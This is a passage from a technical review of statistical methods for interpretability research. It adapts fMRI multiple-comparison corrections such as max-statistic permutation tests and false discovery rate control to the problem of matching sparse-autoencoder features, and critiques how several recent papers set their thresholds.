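A result can decisively reject a null hypothesis without testing the claim being made. In Chen and colleagues' data, 1% of the latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the total link strength in the original model and 42.9% after reinforcement learning. The original figure was already 20 standard deviations above the 33.0% expected if the strengths were shuffled among the links. Someone who had tested only the model after reinforcement learning could easily have credited the training with a pattern that was already there.

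*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes two ways a test can mislead. The test can accept candidates known to be empty, or it can reject all of those and still accept candidates that don't support the intended claim.

A comparison of Pythia models fitted a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and accepted the mapping if either its predictions or the models' overall CKA similarity scored above 0.5. This rule accepted 12 of 20 deliberately broken mappings. CKA compares two sets of activations without using the mapping, so randomly rotating the mapping doesn't change the CKA score. For the same reason, a high CKA between two layers is not evidence that any particular pair of features matches. A direct test changed one model's activations and checked whether the mapped change had the corresponding effect in the other model. It rejected every broken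 mapping and accepted the genuine one in all four settings.

The second problem appeared in SAEs trained on four layers across two Pythia models. The paper labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. It tried this rule on four kinds of artificial latent in each SAE, including random directions and noisy copies of real latents, and the rule rejected all 16.

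The paper then took the 150 latents with the strongest labels from each SAE and ablated them on separate text. A label passed if ablation harmed the model's prediction of the labelled token significantly more than its prediction of other tokens. Of the 600 latents, 405 had enough data and a suitable control, which was a latent with a different label that fired about as often and as strongly. The labels passed for 45% of the selected latents and 0.5% of the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points for the difference. Strong labels are therefore informative about what a latent does, but more than half failed this test.

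Some of those failures could be due to an insensitive test. To check, the paper constructed directions that should affect the labelled token. Ablating them often had the wrong effect in the larger model, so the results there are hard to interpret. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the constructed directions but supported the labels of only 40% of the selected latents. Insensitivity could explain that gap only if real latents have weaker effects than the constructed directions, which is possible. Activating the latents where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, so the result also depends on which effect the researcher looks for.

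*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four sources of error. The first is random variation and uncorrected searches, which call for standard statistics. The second is a measure that fails to capture what the claim is about, which better null models can often reveal. The third is an explanation that fits badly, which researchers can measure. The fourth is non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most fundamental. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and this problem remains even with a perfect null model and any amount of data.

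Suppose part of the activations spreads evenly in every direction across a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with four latents that point north, east, south and west, and another uses north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations with equal accuracy and sparsity. Each latent's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine of 0.71, which passes the usual threshold and is far above chance in 768 dimensions.

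Nothing in the activations favours either set of four directions, so neither correcting for the search nor using more text would reveal which four are the model's features. The paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations in such cases. Here that would mean reporting that both methods found the same plane, without claiming that their individual latents are the same features.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the set of explanations by restricting which ones they allow or by testing more interventions. For instance, ablations could favour one dictionary if the later layers respond differently to north and north-east. But if those layers respond to every direction in the plane in the same way, the choice between the two sets of latents is arbitrary.

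## How does brain imaging correct for searching many places?

Brain imaging researchers have corrected for searching many places since the early 1990s. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and records a signal in each that depends on blood oxygen, a rough indicator of neural activity. To find where the brain responds to a task, researchers test every voxel. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so some will seem to respond even if the task has no effect.

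### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and a minimum cluster of three voxels, 16 voxels were significant, several in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxel was significant, even when they allowed a rate of 25%.

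With a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels in 8,064 tests should pass by chance. Getting 16 is not very surprising, because researchers usually smooth a scan by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which makes false positives come in clumps.

In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies corrected for the number of tests. In 2008, 193 of 260 studies in *NeuroImage* did, as did 9 of 42 in one conference poster session. Many of the others relied on a low p-value and a minimum cluster size, as the salmon analysis did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gets a similar false positive from a randomly initialised language model by leaving out the correction.

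### One threshold for every location

The max-statistic test comes from a 1993 book on multiple testing by Westfall and Young. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, wrote the standard introduction for brain imaging. The test has five steps:

1. Compute a score at every location using the real labels, which record the condition of each scan, such as task or rest.
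2. Shuffle the labels and recompute the score at every location, using the same shuffle for all of them.
3. Keep only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically a thousand or more.
5. Take the 95th percentile of these maxima, including the real one, as the threshold for every location.

A location's corrected p-value is the share of maxima, including the real one, that are at least as high as the location's score.

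Suppose a researcher scans five brain locations six times, three while a person taps their fingers and three at rest. Each location's score is its total signal during tapping minus its total at rest.

| Location | Tapping scans | Rest scans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8, 3, 5 | 7, 4, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 3 | 3, 7, 7 | −4 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 4, 3, 7 | 2 |

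There are 20 ways to label three of the six scans as tapping, which are the real labelling and 19 shuffles. One shuffle swaps the third tapping scan with the first rest scan. The five scores become 8, 4, 6, −4 and −2, and the researcher records only the 8. The 19 shuffles give these maxima:

| Highest score | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shuffles | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

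*Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* gives the exact rule for the threshold. With N maxima and an error rate of α, the threshold is the maximum ranked αN + 1 from the top, with αN rounded down. Here that is the second-highest of the 20 maxima, which is 10, and a location's value has to exceed it.

No shuffle gives any location a score as high as location 1's 20, so location 1's corrected p-value is (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. Six of the 19 shuffles give at least one location a score as high as location 2's 8, so location 2's corrected p-value is (1 + 6)/20 = 0.35. If the researcher had tested only location 2, its p-value would also have been 0.05, because no shuffle gives location 2 itself a score that high.

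### Why the maximum works

A family-wise error happens if at least one unaffected location passes the threshold, which is the same as the highest-scoring unaffected location passing it. The researcher therefore needs the distribution of the maximum. If the task has no effect anywhere, the real labelling is exchangeable with the shuffles, so its maximum has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than the maxima of all 19 shuffles.

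Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) also derives this from the formula that gave the chance levels for random directions. That formula assumes that the candidates are independent. The permutation test doesn't need this assumption, because each shuffle moves the labels of whole scans and leaves the correlations between locations intact.

This is its main advantage over the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, but it sets the same threshold whether they are independent or nearly identical. Suppose 1,000 locations form 100 independent groups of ten, and all the locations in a group carry the same signal. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00005 at a single location. The max-statistic test in effect corrects for 100 tests and requires about 0.0005. For a normally distributed score,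 that lowers the threshold from 3.9 to 3.3 standard deviations. If all 1,000 locations were independent, the two thresholds would be almost the same.

In the finger-tapping example, Bonferroni could never find anything, since it requires a p-value of 0.01 and 20 labellings can't give one below 0.05.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, prove that this advantage is about as large as it can be when real effects are rare and dependence stays within fairly small blocks of tests. As the number of tests grows under these conditions, the permutation threshold approaches the ideal one, which could be set only by knowing which locations are unaffected and how their scores depend on each other. No other single threshold can then find more effects at the same family-wise error rate.

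### What the test assumes

Exchangeability can fail in an ordinary experiment. *PET Single-Subject Example*, from the manual for the permutation-testing program SnPM, uses 12 brain scans of one person who alternated between finger movements and rest. The session lasted more than two hours, and the person's mental state may have changed during that time. If a shuffle labels the first six scans as movement and the last six as rest, the difference between the two groups will include any such change.

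The manual's solution is to shuffle labels only within blocks of four consecutive scans, which reduces the number of possible labellings from 924 to 216. Blocks of two would give better protection against changes over time, but would leave only 64 labellings. With blocks of four, the corrected threshold was 4.98, and 70 voxels exceeded it.

Another condition, subset pivotality, requires the scores at unaffected locations to have the same joint distribution whether or not other locations respond. The family-wise error rate then stays below 5% no matter how many locations respond. Without this condition, the 5% limit may be guaranteed only when no location responds.

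According to Meinshausen and colleagues, subset pivotality holds in the usual setting, where each location's p-value depends only on the labels and that location's own data. It can fail if researchers first rescale every scan to the same overall average. A strong response in one large region then lowers the readings everywhere else during the task, so even unaffected locations show a difference. Subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary for controlling the error rate.

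The test also works best when every location has a similar null distribution. Suppose the scanner recorded location 4 in different units, making its readings ten times as large. Location 4 would then usually have the largest shuffled score. The maximum would reach 20 in 10 of the 19 shuffles, raising location 1's corrected p-value from 0.05 to 0.55. The test would still control false positives, but one badly scaled location would hide a real response in another.

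*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) therefore recommends scores whose null distribution doesn't depend on the units of measurement or on unknown quantities such as the amount of noise. A t-statistic or a correlation usually qualifies, but a raw difference or regression coefficient does not.

### The minimum-p and step-down versions

When the null distributions differ across locations, researchers can put the locations on a common scale by converting each score to a p-value. They then keep the lowest p-value from each shuffle instead of the highest score. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* gives the formula for this version. Researchers can calculate the p-values from the same shuffles by ranking each location's score among all the scores that location receives.

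Rescaling location 4 then makes no difference, but the p-values are coarse. Some location has the lowest possible p-value, 0.05, in three of the 20 labellings. Locations 1 and 2 therefore both get a corrected p-value of 3/20 = 0.15, even though location 1 has a much higher score. The problem grows with the number of locations, because with too few shuffles, some location will reach the lowest possible p-value in almost every shuffle. Detecting anything at the 5% level takes roughly 20 shuffles per independent location, which would be about 160,000 shuffles for the salmon scan if all its voxels were independent.

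The step-down version finds more effects by removing locations once they are declared significant. A real response raises the shuffled maxima because many shuffles keep two of the three tapping scans together, and in those shuffles location 1 still scores between 4 and 8. After declaring location 1 significant, the researcher drops it and recomputes the maxima from the other four locations. Only three shuffles now reach 8, so location 2's corrected p-value falls from 0.35 to 0.20. That is still not significant, so the procedure stops.

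Holm's method applies the same idea to the Bonferroni correction. If the lowest of V p-values passes at 0.05/V, the next lowest has to pass at 0.05/(V − 1), and so on.

Brainder explains why stepping down is safe with a principle called closed testing. A researcher may declare an effect at a location if a valid test rejects every joint null hypothesis that includes it. With five locations, each location belongs to 16 such hypotheses, and with thousands of locations there are far too many to test. Using the maximum score avoids testing them all. Every group that contains location 1 has the same highest real score, 20, and a smaller group can't have higher shuffled maxima than all five locations together. Rejecting the hypothesis for all five therefore means the other 15 are rejected too.

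### What happened when assumptions failed

A real response usually covers many neighbouring voxels, so researchers often test clusters instead of single voxels. They choose a cluster-defining threshold, group adjacent voxels that exceed it, and test whether any group is larger than expected by chance. For many years, the most popular software calculated the sizes expected by chance from a formula instead of by shuffling.

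*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested this practice by assigning imaginary tasks to scans of resting people and running 3 million group analyses. Since nobody had performed a task, only about 5% of the analyses should have found a response. With a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01, the formulas gave error rates of 50% or more, according to Nichols's *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016). A threshold of 0.001 was much better, but the error rate was still almost always above 5%. For single voxels, the formulas were, if anything, too strict.

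The formulas assume that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the scan is equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans, the correlation extends much further and the smoothness varies. The permutation test makes neither assumption, and its error rate was close to 5% in most settings.

*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply from the formulas' defenders, argues that the method fails only at lenient cluster-defining thresholds, and that theory had predicted this. This fairly describes the worst failures, but the warning had not reached many users. Of 480 published studies that gave enough detail, 115 used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient.

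Demanding a lower p-value would not have solved the problem. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports 18,000 further analyses that used one of the formulas. False positives should have been a fifth as common at a nominal rate of 1% as at 5%, but they were 69% as common. An incorrect null distribution is often least accurate in the extreme tail, which is the part that a correction for a large search relies on.

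The permutation test also failed in some cases. A test of whether a single group's average response differs from zero has no condition labels to shuffle, so researchers randomly reverse the sign of each person's data instead. This is valid only if the errors are symmetric around zero. In some of the resting scans the errors were not symmetric, probably because of artifacts from breathing and heartbeat, and the test produced too many false positives. At the worst-affected site, Eklund and colleagues brought the error rate down to 5% only by using two-sided tests and an artifact-removal program that they had retrained on that site's data.

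The 2016 paper originally implied that its findings cast doubt on 40,000 fMRI studies, but this was later corrected. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst cluster threshold and around 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. He did not consider all of these papers wrong, since a strong effect can still be significant after a biased p-value is corrected.

### The cost in missed effects

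Controlling the family-wise error rate for single voxels works well but misses many real effects. Eklund and colleagues say that researchers therefore seldom use it and often control the false discovery rate instead.

The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the V p-values from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05·k/V, and counts the k lowest p-values as significant. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 voxels have p-values below 0.0005. Chance should produce about 50 such voxels, or 5% of the 1,000, so the method counts them all as significant. Bonferroni would count only voxels with p-values below 0.0000005.

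In the salmon, chance should have produced about eight of the 16 significant voxels. That is a false discovery rate of about 50%, so even a limit of 25% excluded them.

The false discovery rate suits a map of many responses, where a few errors do little harm. It gives weaker support to a claim about a single voxel, because a researcher who picks the most interesting of the 1,000 voxels may have picked one of the 50 false ones.

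Testing clusters can also detect weaker effects, but the conclusion is less precise. Knieper, Müller-Voggel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* that a significant cluster shows only that there is an effect somewhere, although researchers often interpret it as showing where the effect is.

*GLOW* (Higger, 2026) applies the max-statistic test to a hierarchy of nested regions, from single voxels up to the whole image. When Higger planted artificial effects in real brain scans, the method recovered an effect as a single region in 57% of trials, compared with 35% for the best alternative. It did much worse than the alternatives in artificial noise without spatial correlation, where the hierarchy contained the planted effect but the effect did not reach significance in the permutation test.

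None of these corrections removes the bias in the size of the best score. Bennett and colleagues warn that selecting voxels for their high correlation inflates the correlation that researchers then report. Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring the correlation on separate data, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg did with F1.

### Matching brain networks

Matching brain networks is the closest precedent for matching features. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits a set of scans into spatial maps, each showing regions whose activity rises and falls together. Like the latents in a dictionary, the maps have no labels or fixed order, so researchers have to pair them by similarity.

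Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, applied ICA separately to a database of published task results from nearly 30,000 people and to scans of 36 people at rest. Each analysis gave 20 components, some of which were artifacts. Smith and colleagues paired ten networks across the two sources by the correlation between their maps. *Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence* later found corresponding networks for all ten pairs in new data from the Human Connectome Project.

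To judge such a correlation, researchers have to account for the number of possible pairs and the smoothness of the maps. *Resting-State fMRI Functional Connectivity Is Associated with Sleepiness, Imagery, and Discontinuity of Mind* matched its 20 components to nine of the maps from the task database, and the weakest of the ten pairs had a correlation of 0.25. It used random field theory to estimate that a smooth map contains 703 independent measurements, far fewer than the number of voxels.

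There are 20 × 9 = 180 possible pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0003 for each. With 703 independent measurements, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.13, so a correlation of 0.25 is well above chance. Treating 50,000 voxels as independent would have lowered the cut-off to about 0.015, which almost any resemblance could pass.

Even a cut-off of 0.13 may be too low, because the calculation treats unrelated maps as arbitrary smooth patterns. Many brain networks are roughly symmetrical across the two hemispheres. If symmetry halved the number of independent measurements, the cut-off would rise to 0.18. The weakest pair would still pass, but shared anatomy could raise chance correlations in other ways.

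Later studies often use the same template maps with simpler rules. *Amplification and Suppression of Distinct Brainwide Activity Patterns by Catecholamines* selected the component most correlated with each of the ten networks. In one condition the correlations averaged 0.41, but the lowest was 0.16, which could be close to the chance level. *Neural Networks Implicated in Autobiographical Memory Training* kept only components with a correlation above 0.3, which would have discarded the pair at 0.25 even though that match was far better than the estimated chance level.

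## How can the test be applied to feature matching?

The max-statistic test carries over to features with few changes. Candidate latents replace brain locations, documents replace scans, and researchers shuffle how documents are paired between the two dictionaries' records. Most difficulties arise because some latents fire thousands of times more often than others, and because researchers can collect almost unlimited text.

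### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has 40 features from method A and wants to use activation correlation to find which of them have a counterpart among the 24,576 latents in method B's dictionary.

1. Fix the score, the pairing rule and the candidate set before looking at any results. The candidate set includes every layer, seed, firing threshold and group of latents that the search may use.
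2. Keep both trained dictionaries as they are. Run them once on documents from outside their training data, cut to equal length, and store all the firing strengths.
3. Search B's dictionary for the best match to each feature and record the 40 scores.
4. Shuffle the documents in B's record, using the same shuffle for every latent, so that each document in A's record is paired with an arbitrary document in B's.
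5. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data, including the pairing and any choice of layer or threshold.
6. Store the best score for each feature and the highest of the 40.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times, for example 999.
8. Set the threshold. With a 5% error rate and 1,000 values, including the real one, it is the 51st highest value, and a score has to exceed it.
9. Correct for the number of features. For one feature chosen in advance, use that feature's own stored scores. For all 40 together, use the stored highest scores.

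The table shows invented results for three of the 40 features.

| Feature | Real best score | Shuffles where this feature scores as high | p-value if tested alone | Shuffles where any feature scores as high | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 11 | 0.012 | 340 | 0.341 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 420 | 0.421 | 999 | 1 |

Feature 2 would count as matched if the researcher had planned to test only that feature. As one of 40, it doesn't.

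The dictionaries stay fixed, so the language model has to process the text only once, and each shuffle requires only another search through stored numbers. For the same reason, the result applies only to these two trained dictionaries, and another run of method B might give a different answer.

The shuffle has to be the same for all latents because latents in a dictionary are related. If B's dictionary has ten near-identical latents for legal text, they all match a feature by chance or none of them do. Shuffling each one separately would create ten independent opportunities for a chance match instead of one, which would make the threshold too high.

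Repeating the whole search on the shuffled data matters most when the pairing rule is complicated. A researcher who uses the Hungarian algorithm on the real data but records each feature's best match in the shuffled data is comparing two different quantities. Even with the same rule, the threshold for a one-to-one pairing is only approximate, because the real pairs take some candidates that are still available in the shuffled data.

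### When only decoder directions are available

In the running example, method A's feature is just a direction, so there may be no firing strengths to shuffle. The researcher can instead apply the same random rotation to all of A's features and search B's dictionary again. The other steps stay the same.

An unrestricted rotation amounts to the null model of random directions, with its cut-off of 0.17. That cut-off is too lenient if both methods place their directions where the activations vary most. A restricted rotation avoids this problem. The researcher sorts the principal components of the activations by variance, divides them into blocks of similar variance, and rotates only within each block. This preserves the angles between A's features and the share of each feature in each block.

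In the earlier example, 50 of the 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variance. Rotating separately within those 50 dimensions and within the other 718 gives a typical best cosine of about 0.48, the same as for random directions with the data's covariance. If most latents share a common direction, the researcher can treat it as a separate block and leave it unrotated, so that it raises the null scores as much as the real ones.

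The choice of blocks is a matter of judgement. A single block gives the unrestricted rotation, and 768 blocks leave nothing to rotate, so it makes sense to report the result for several divisions. The p-values also have a weaker basis than those from shuffled documents, because they depend on the assumption that an unrelated dictionary is equally likely to have any orientation within the blocks. Sampling more text can't guarantee that this assumption holds.

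### The closest existing test compares whole layers

The work of Gröger and colleagues on comparing models layer by layer is the closest existing use of this procedure. For each pair of models, they take the highest similarity between any two layers, T. They then shuffle the inputs of one model, with the same shuffle for all its layers, and record the new maximum each time. These maxima give a p-value and a threshold, τ, by the same rules as in brain imaging. Gröger and colleagues also report a calibrated score for similarity measures whose maximum is 1:

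T_cal = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

The calibrated score can reverse a ranking. If a pair of shallow models has a maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, its calibrated score is 0.20. A pair of deep models with a higher maximum of 0.45 but a threshold of 0.35 has a calibrated score of only 0.15.

They checked the method on artificial data, where they knew whether two sets of activations were related. When the sets were unrelated, the false positive rate stayed at or below 5% for all the sample sizes and widths they tried. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. They also tried calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum. The maximum still grew with the number of layers, because each added pair brings another chance of a false positive. The correction therefore has to apply to the maximum itself.

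The thresholds became stable after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. Two hundred shuffles are enough for a 5% threshold, but not for the very low p-values that a Bonferroni correction over thousands of features would require.

They applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the capability ranking of the language models. Linear CKA and Procrustes compare the overall geometry of two layers. Neighbourhood overlap is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other.

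| Similarity measure | Correlation with ranking, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The fall described earlier for linear CKA also appears in the two other measures of overall geometry. In feature matching, raw best scores can similarly show a trend across dictionaries of different sizes even if the dictionaries' real overlap is constant.

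### Which null scores set the threshold

Researchers can run the right shuffles and still take the threshold from the wrong set of scores. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, trained SAEs with 128 features on 137,154 Reddit posts about ChatGPT. They compared these features with another method's by the cosine similarity of their activations across posts. They then shuffled each of the other method's features across posts and matched the shuffled features to the SAE features with the Hungarian algorithm. For a permitted error rate of α, they set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the matched scores pooled from all the shuffles, and linked any two features whose real score reached it.

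Each shuffle gives 128 matched pairs. If α is 5%, an average of 6.4 of them reach the threshold, even though the features don't correspond. The threshold then applies to all 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible pairs, so two unrelated sets of features would have at least six links on average. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the highest scores from each shuffle would produce one or more false links in only 5% of such comparisons.

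Dai and colleagues classify each feature by its links. A feature with one partner is a match, one with several is a split or merge, and one with none is unmatched. The table compares the 128 SAE features with those from two simpler methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). K-means divides the posts into clusters, and the two directions of each PCA component count as separate features.

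| Other method | One-to-one matches | Splits or merges | Found only by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 6 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 |

With so few unmatched features, half a dozen chance links could make some features appear to have a counterpart when they don't, and the number found only by the SAE would then be too low. A later step removes a split or merge link if both features have better partners elsewhere, but it keeps a chance link if that is a feature's only link. The error rate is acceptable for the paper's purpose of showing that the methods find broadly the same topics, but it is too high to support a claim that one particular feature has a match.

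Posts are natural units to shuffle, but these span three years. In the week after the release of GPT-5, 27% of posts complained about the new model, the removal of an older model or lost conversations. Two unrelated features that both peaked that week would appear to match when compared against shuffles across the whole period. Shuffling posts only within each week would remove this effect.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained an SAE with 22,528 latents on a model that predicts fluid motion. They looked for latents whose total activation over time follows the fluid's enstrophy, a measure of how much it swirls. The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85. To set a threshold, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30.

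If that percentile is taken over the correlations of all latents, each unrelated latent has a 1% chance of passing, and about 225 of the 22,528 would pass even if none were related to enstrophy. About 10% of latents (roughly 2,250) passed, so about a tenth of those could be due to chance. The threshold would keep the false discovery rate reasonable but do almost nothing to prevent at least one false positive. If the percentile is instead taken over only the highest correlation from each shuffle, the probability of any false positive is about 1%, although 100 shuffles are too few to estimate it well.

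A second ranking in the same study had a threshold of 0.48. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so shuffling should give the same null distribution for any two series of the same length, unless there are ties. Thresholds as different as 0.30 and 0.48 suggest that 100 shuffles were not enough or that the two calculations differed.

The order of the time steps is probably a bigger problem than the percentile. Many quantities rise or fall steadily during a simulation, and two quantities that only rise have a rank correlation of 1, whatever they measure. Shuffling the time steps removes the trend from the null scores but not from the real one. A better test would compare each latent's activations with the enstrophy of other simulations at the same time steps. The SAE's training data came from 112 simulations, enough for a p-value as low as about 0.01. Because so many latents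 passed, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald don't think a correlation with enstrophy identifies the ones that matter.

### Testing a set of matches

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching for every shuffle, as the procedure requires, but tested the average match instead of the best one. They trained SAEs on three models that process video, sound and text together. From each SAE, they selected between 184 and 190 features that followed the brain activity of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They matched features between each pair of models with the Hungarian algorithm, using the absolute correlation of their activations over 13,383 time points.

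To build the null distribution, they circularly shifted one model's entire record and solved the matching again, for all 12,044 shifts between 5% and 95% of the record's length. The average correlation of the real pairs was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models. No shift produced an average above about 0.04, so the p-value is 1/12,045, or 0.00008.

This is strong evidence that the sets of features are related, but it doesn't test any single pair. An average of 0.53 could mean that every pair has a correlation of 0.53, or that half the pairs match perfectly and the rest are at the chance level. Storing the highest correlation from each shift as well as the average would have given a threshold for individual pairs with almost no extra computation.

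The way the features were selected also makes a match more likely. Zhang and colleagues chose the features in all three models because they correlated with the same brain recordings, and two features that both follow a third signal tend to correlate with each other. The shifts don't repeat this selection, so the null scores don't include its effect. The effect is probably modest, though. If two features have only the brain signal in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with it. For that product to reach 0.53, each feature would need a correlation of about 0.73 with the brain signal, but predictions from the models' full activations had an average correlation of less than 0.4 with the brain responses.

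### Rare latents raise the threshold for all

The max-statistic test works best when every candidate has a similar null distribution. This is roughly true of a network's layers but often not of latents, because a latent that rarely fires can get a high correlation from a few shared firings.

Suppose a sample has 10,000 short posts, and a feature from method A fires on 20 of them. Method B's dictionary has 20,000 common latents that each fire on 100 posts and 1,000 rare latents that each fire on a different single post. All latents fire at constant strength.

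| Candidates in the search | 5% threshold | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Common latents only | 0.09 | A common latent that shares four posts with the feature |
| Common and rare latents | 0.22 | A rare latent whose only post is one of the feature's 20 |

In almost nine out of ten shuffles, at least one of the 1,000 rare latents shares its post with the feature, so the rare latents determine the threshold despite being nearly useless as evidence. If a common latent is related to the feature and fires on eight of the feature's 20 posts, its correlation is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.22. The test misses this relationship, even though the probability that any of the 20,000 common latents would share eight posts with the feature by chance is only about 2 in 10 million.

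Dividing each correlation by its standard deviation across shuffles does not solve the problem, because it divides every correlation by the same number. When researchers shuffle independent inputs, the standard deviation of a Pearson correlation is always 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. Here it is 0.01 for both rare and common latents. Their distributions differ in shape, since a rare latent has a correlation just below zero in almost every shuffle and a very high one in a few. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem with whole layers, where standardised scores were unreliable if the null distribution was lopsided.

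The simplest remedy is to leave out latents that fire too rarely. In the example, a minimum of ten posts would bring the threshold back to 0.09. Researchers have to choose the minimum before seeing the scores, and should count documents instead of tokens. Leaving out rare latents is safe for claiming a match, but it weakens a claim of novelty because one of the excluded latents could match the feature.

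A second remedy keeps every latent but replaces its correlation with a p-value. The researcher stores the lowest p-value from each shuffle, as in the minimum-p version of the brain imaging test. Estimating these p-values would take hundreds of thousands of shuffles for a dictionary this size. If the score depends only on which posts the latents fire on, the researcher can instead calculate them directly from the hypergeometric distribution. A latent that fires on one post can't have a p-value below 0.002, so it can never count as a match on its own. The common latent with eight shared posts has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹² and passes easily.

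Researchers can also group the candidates by how often they fire and set a threshold for each group. With two groups, each gets half of the permitted 5%. The threshold for the common latents in the example stays at 0.09, and the rare latents affect only their own group's threshold. Grouping works with any score and needs few extra shuffles, but each additional group makes all the thresholds stricter.

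The features being tested cause the same problem. If the researcher takes the highest score across 40 features and two of them are very rare, most of the maxima will come from those two. Setting a separate threshold for each feature avoids this, but the researcher then has to correct the p-values for testing 40 features.

### Family-wise error or false discovery rate

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features, calculates a p-value for each from its own best scores, and finds that 300 of the p-values are at most 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg method at a false discovery rate of 5% allows p-values up to 0.05 × 300/1,000 = 0.015, so all 300 features count as matched. 999 shuffles make the p-values precise enough for this. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values of at most 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 shuffles. Storing the highest score across all features also controls the family-wise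 error rate and needs only 999 shuffles, but rare features may then determine the threshold.

As in brain imaging, the false discovery rate suits an overall estimate, such as the share of features in one dictionary that have counterparts in another. A claim about one feature picked from the results needs family-wise control or a fresh test on new documents. The Benjamini–Hochberg method guarantees its false discovery rate only when the p-values are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Tests of features from one dictionary on the same text are not independent, so the 5% limit may not hold.

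Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate for SAE latents with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents, but provides no information about the outcome beyond what the real latents provide. In this case, the outcome is whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The method has four steps:

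1. Create a knockoff for each latent.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the latents and knockoffs together.
3. Calculate Wⱼ for each latent j, which is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Select the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the lowest value for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the permitted rate.

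A latent without a real effect is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of clearly negative values therefore estimates how many of the clearly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences and a permitted rate of 10%. The method selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had equally strong negative values.

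The null hypothesis here is that a latent adds no information about a sentence's sentiment once the other latents are known. It doesn't concern whether the latent has a match in another dictionary. A latent for surnames could be real, reappear in every dictionary and still fail this test. The test also can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. It may have lacked the power to detect weak effects, and if two latents carry the same information, neither adds much to the other.

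The 10% is also an average over repetitions of the study, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The 10% figure depends on knockoffs that imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, although SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The paper's claim that the method does not assume normality is therefore too strong.

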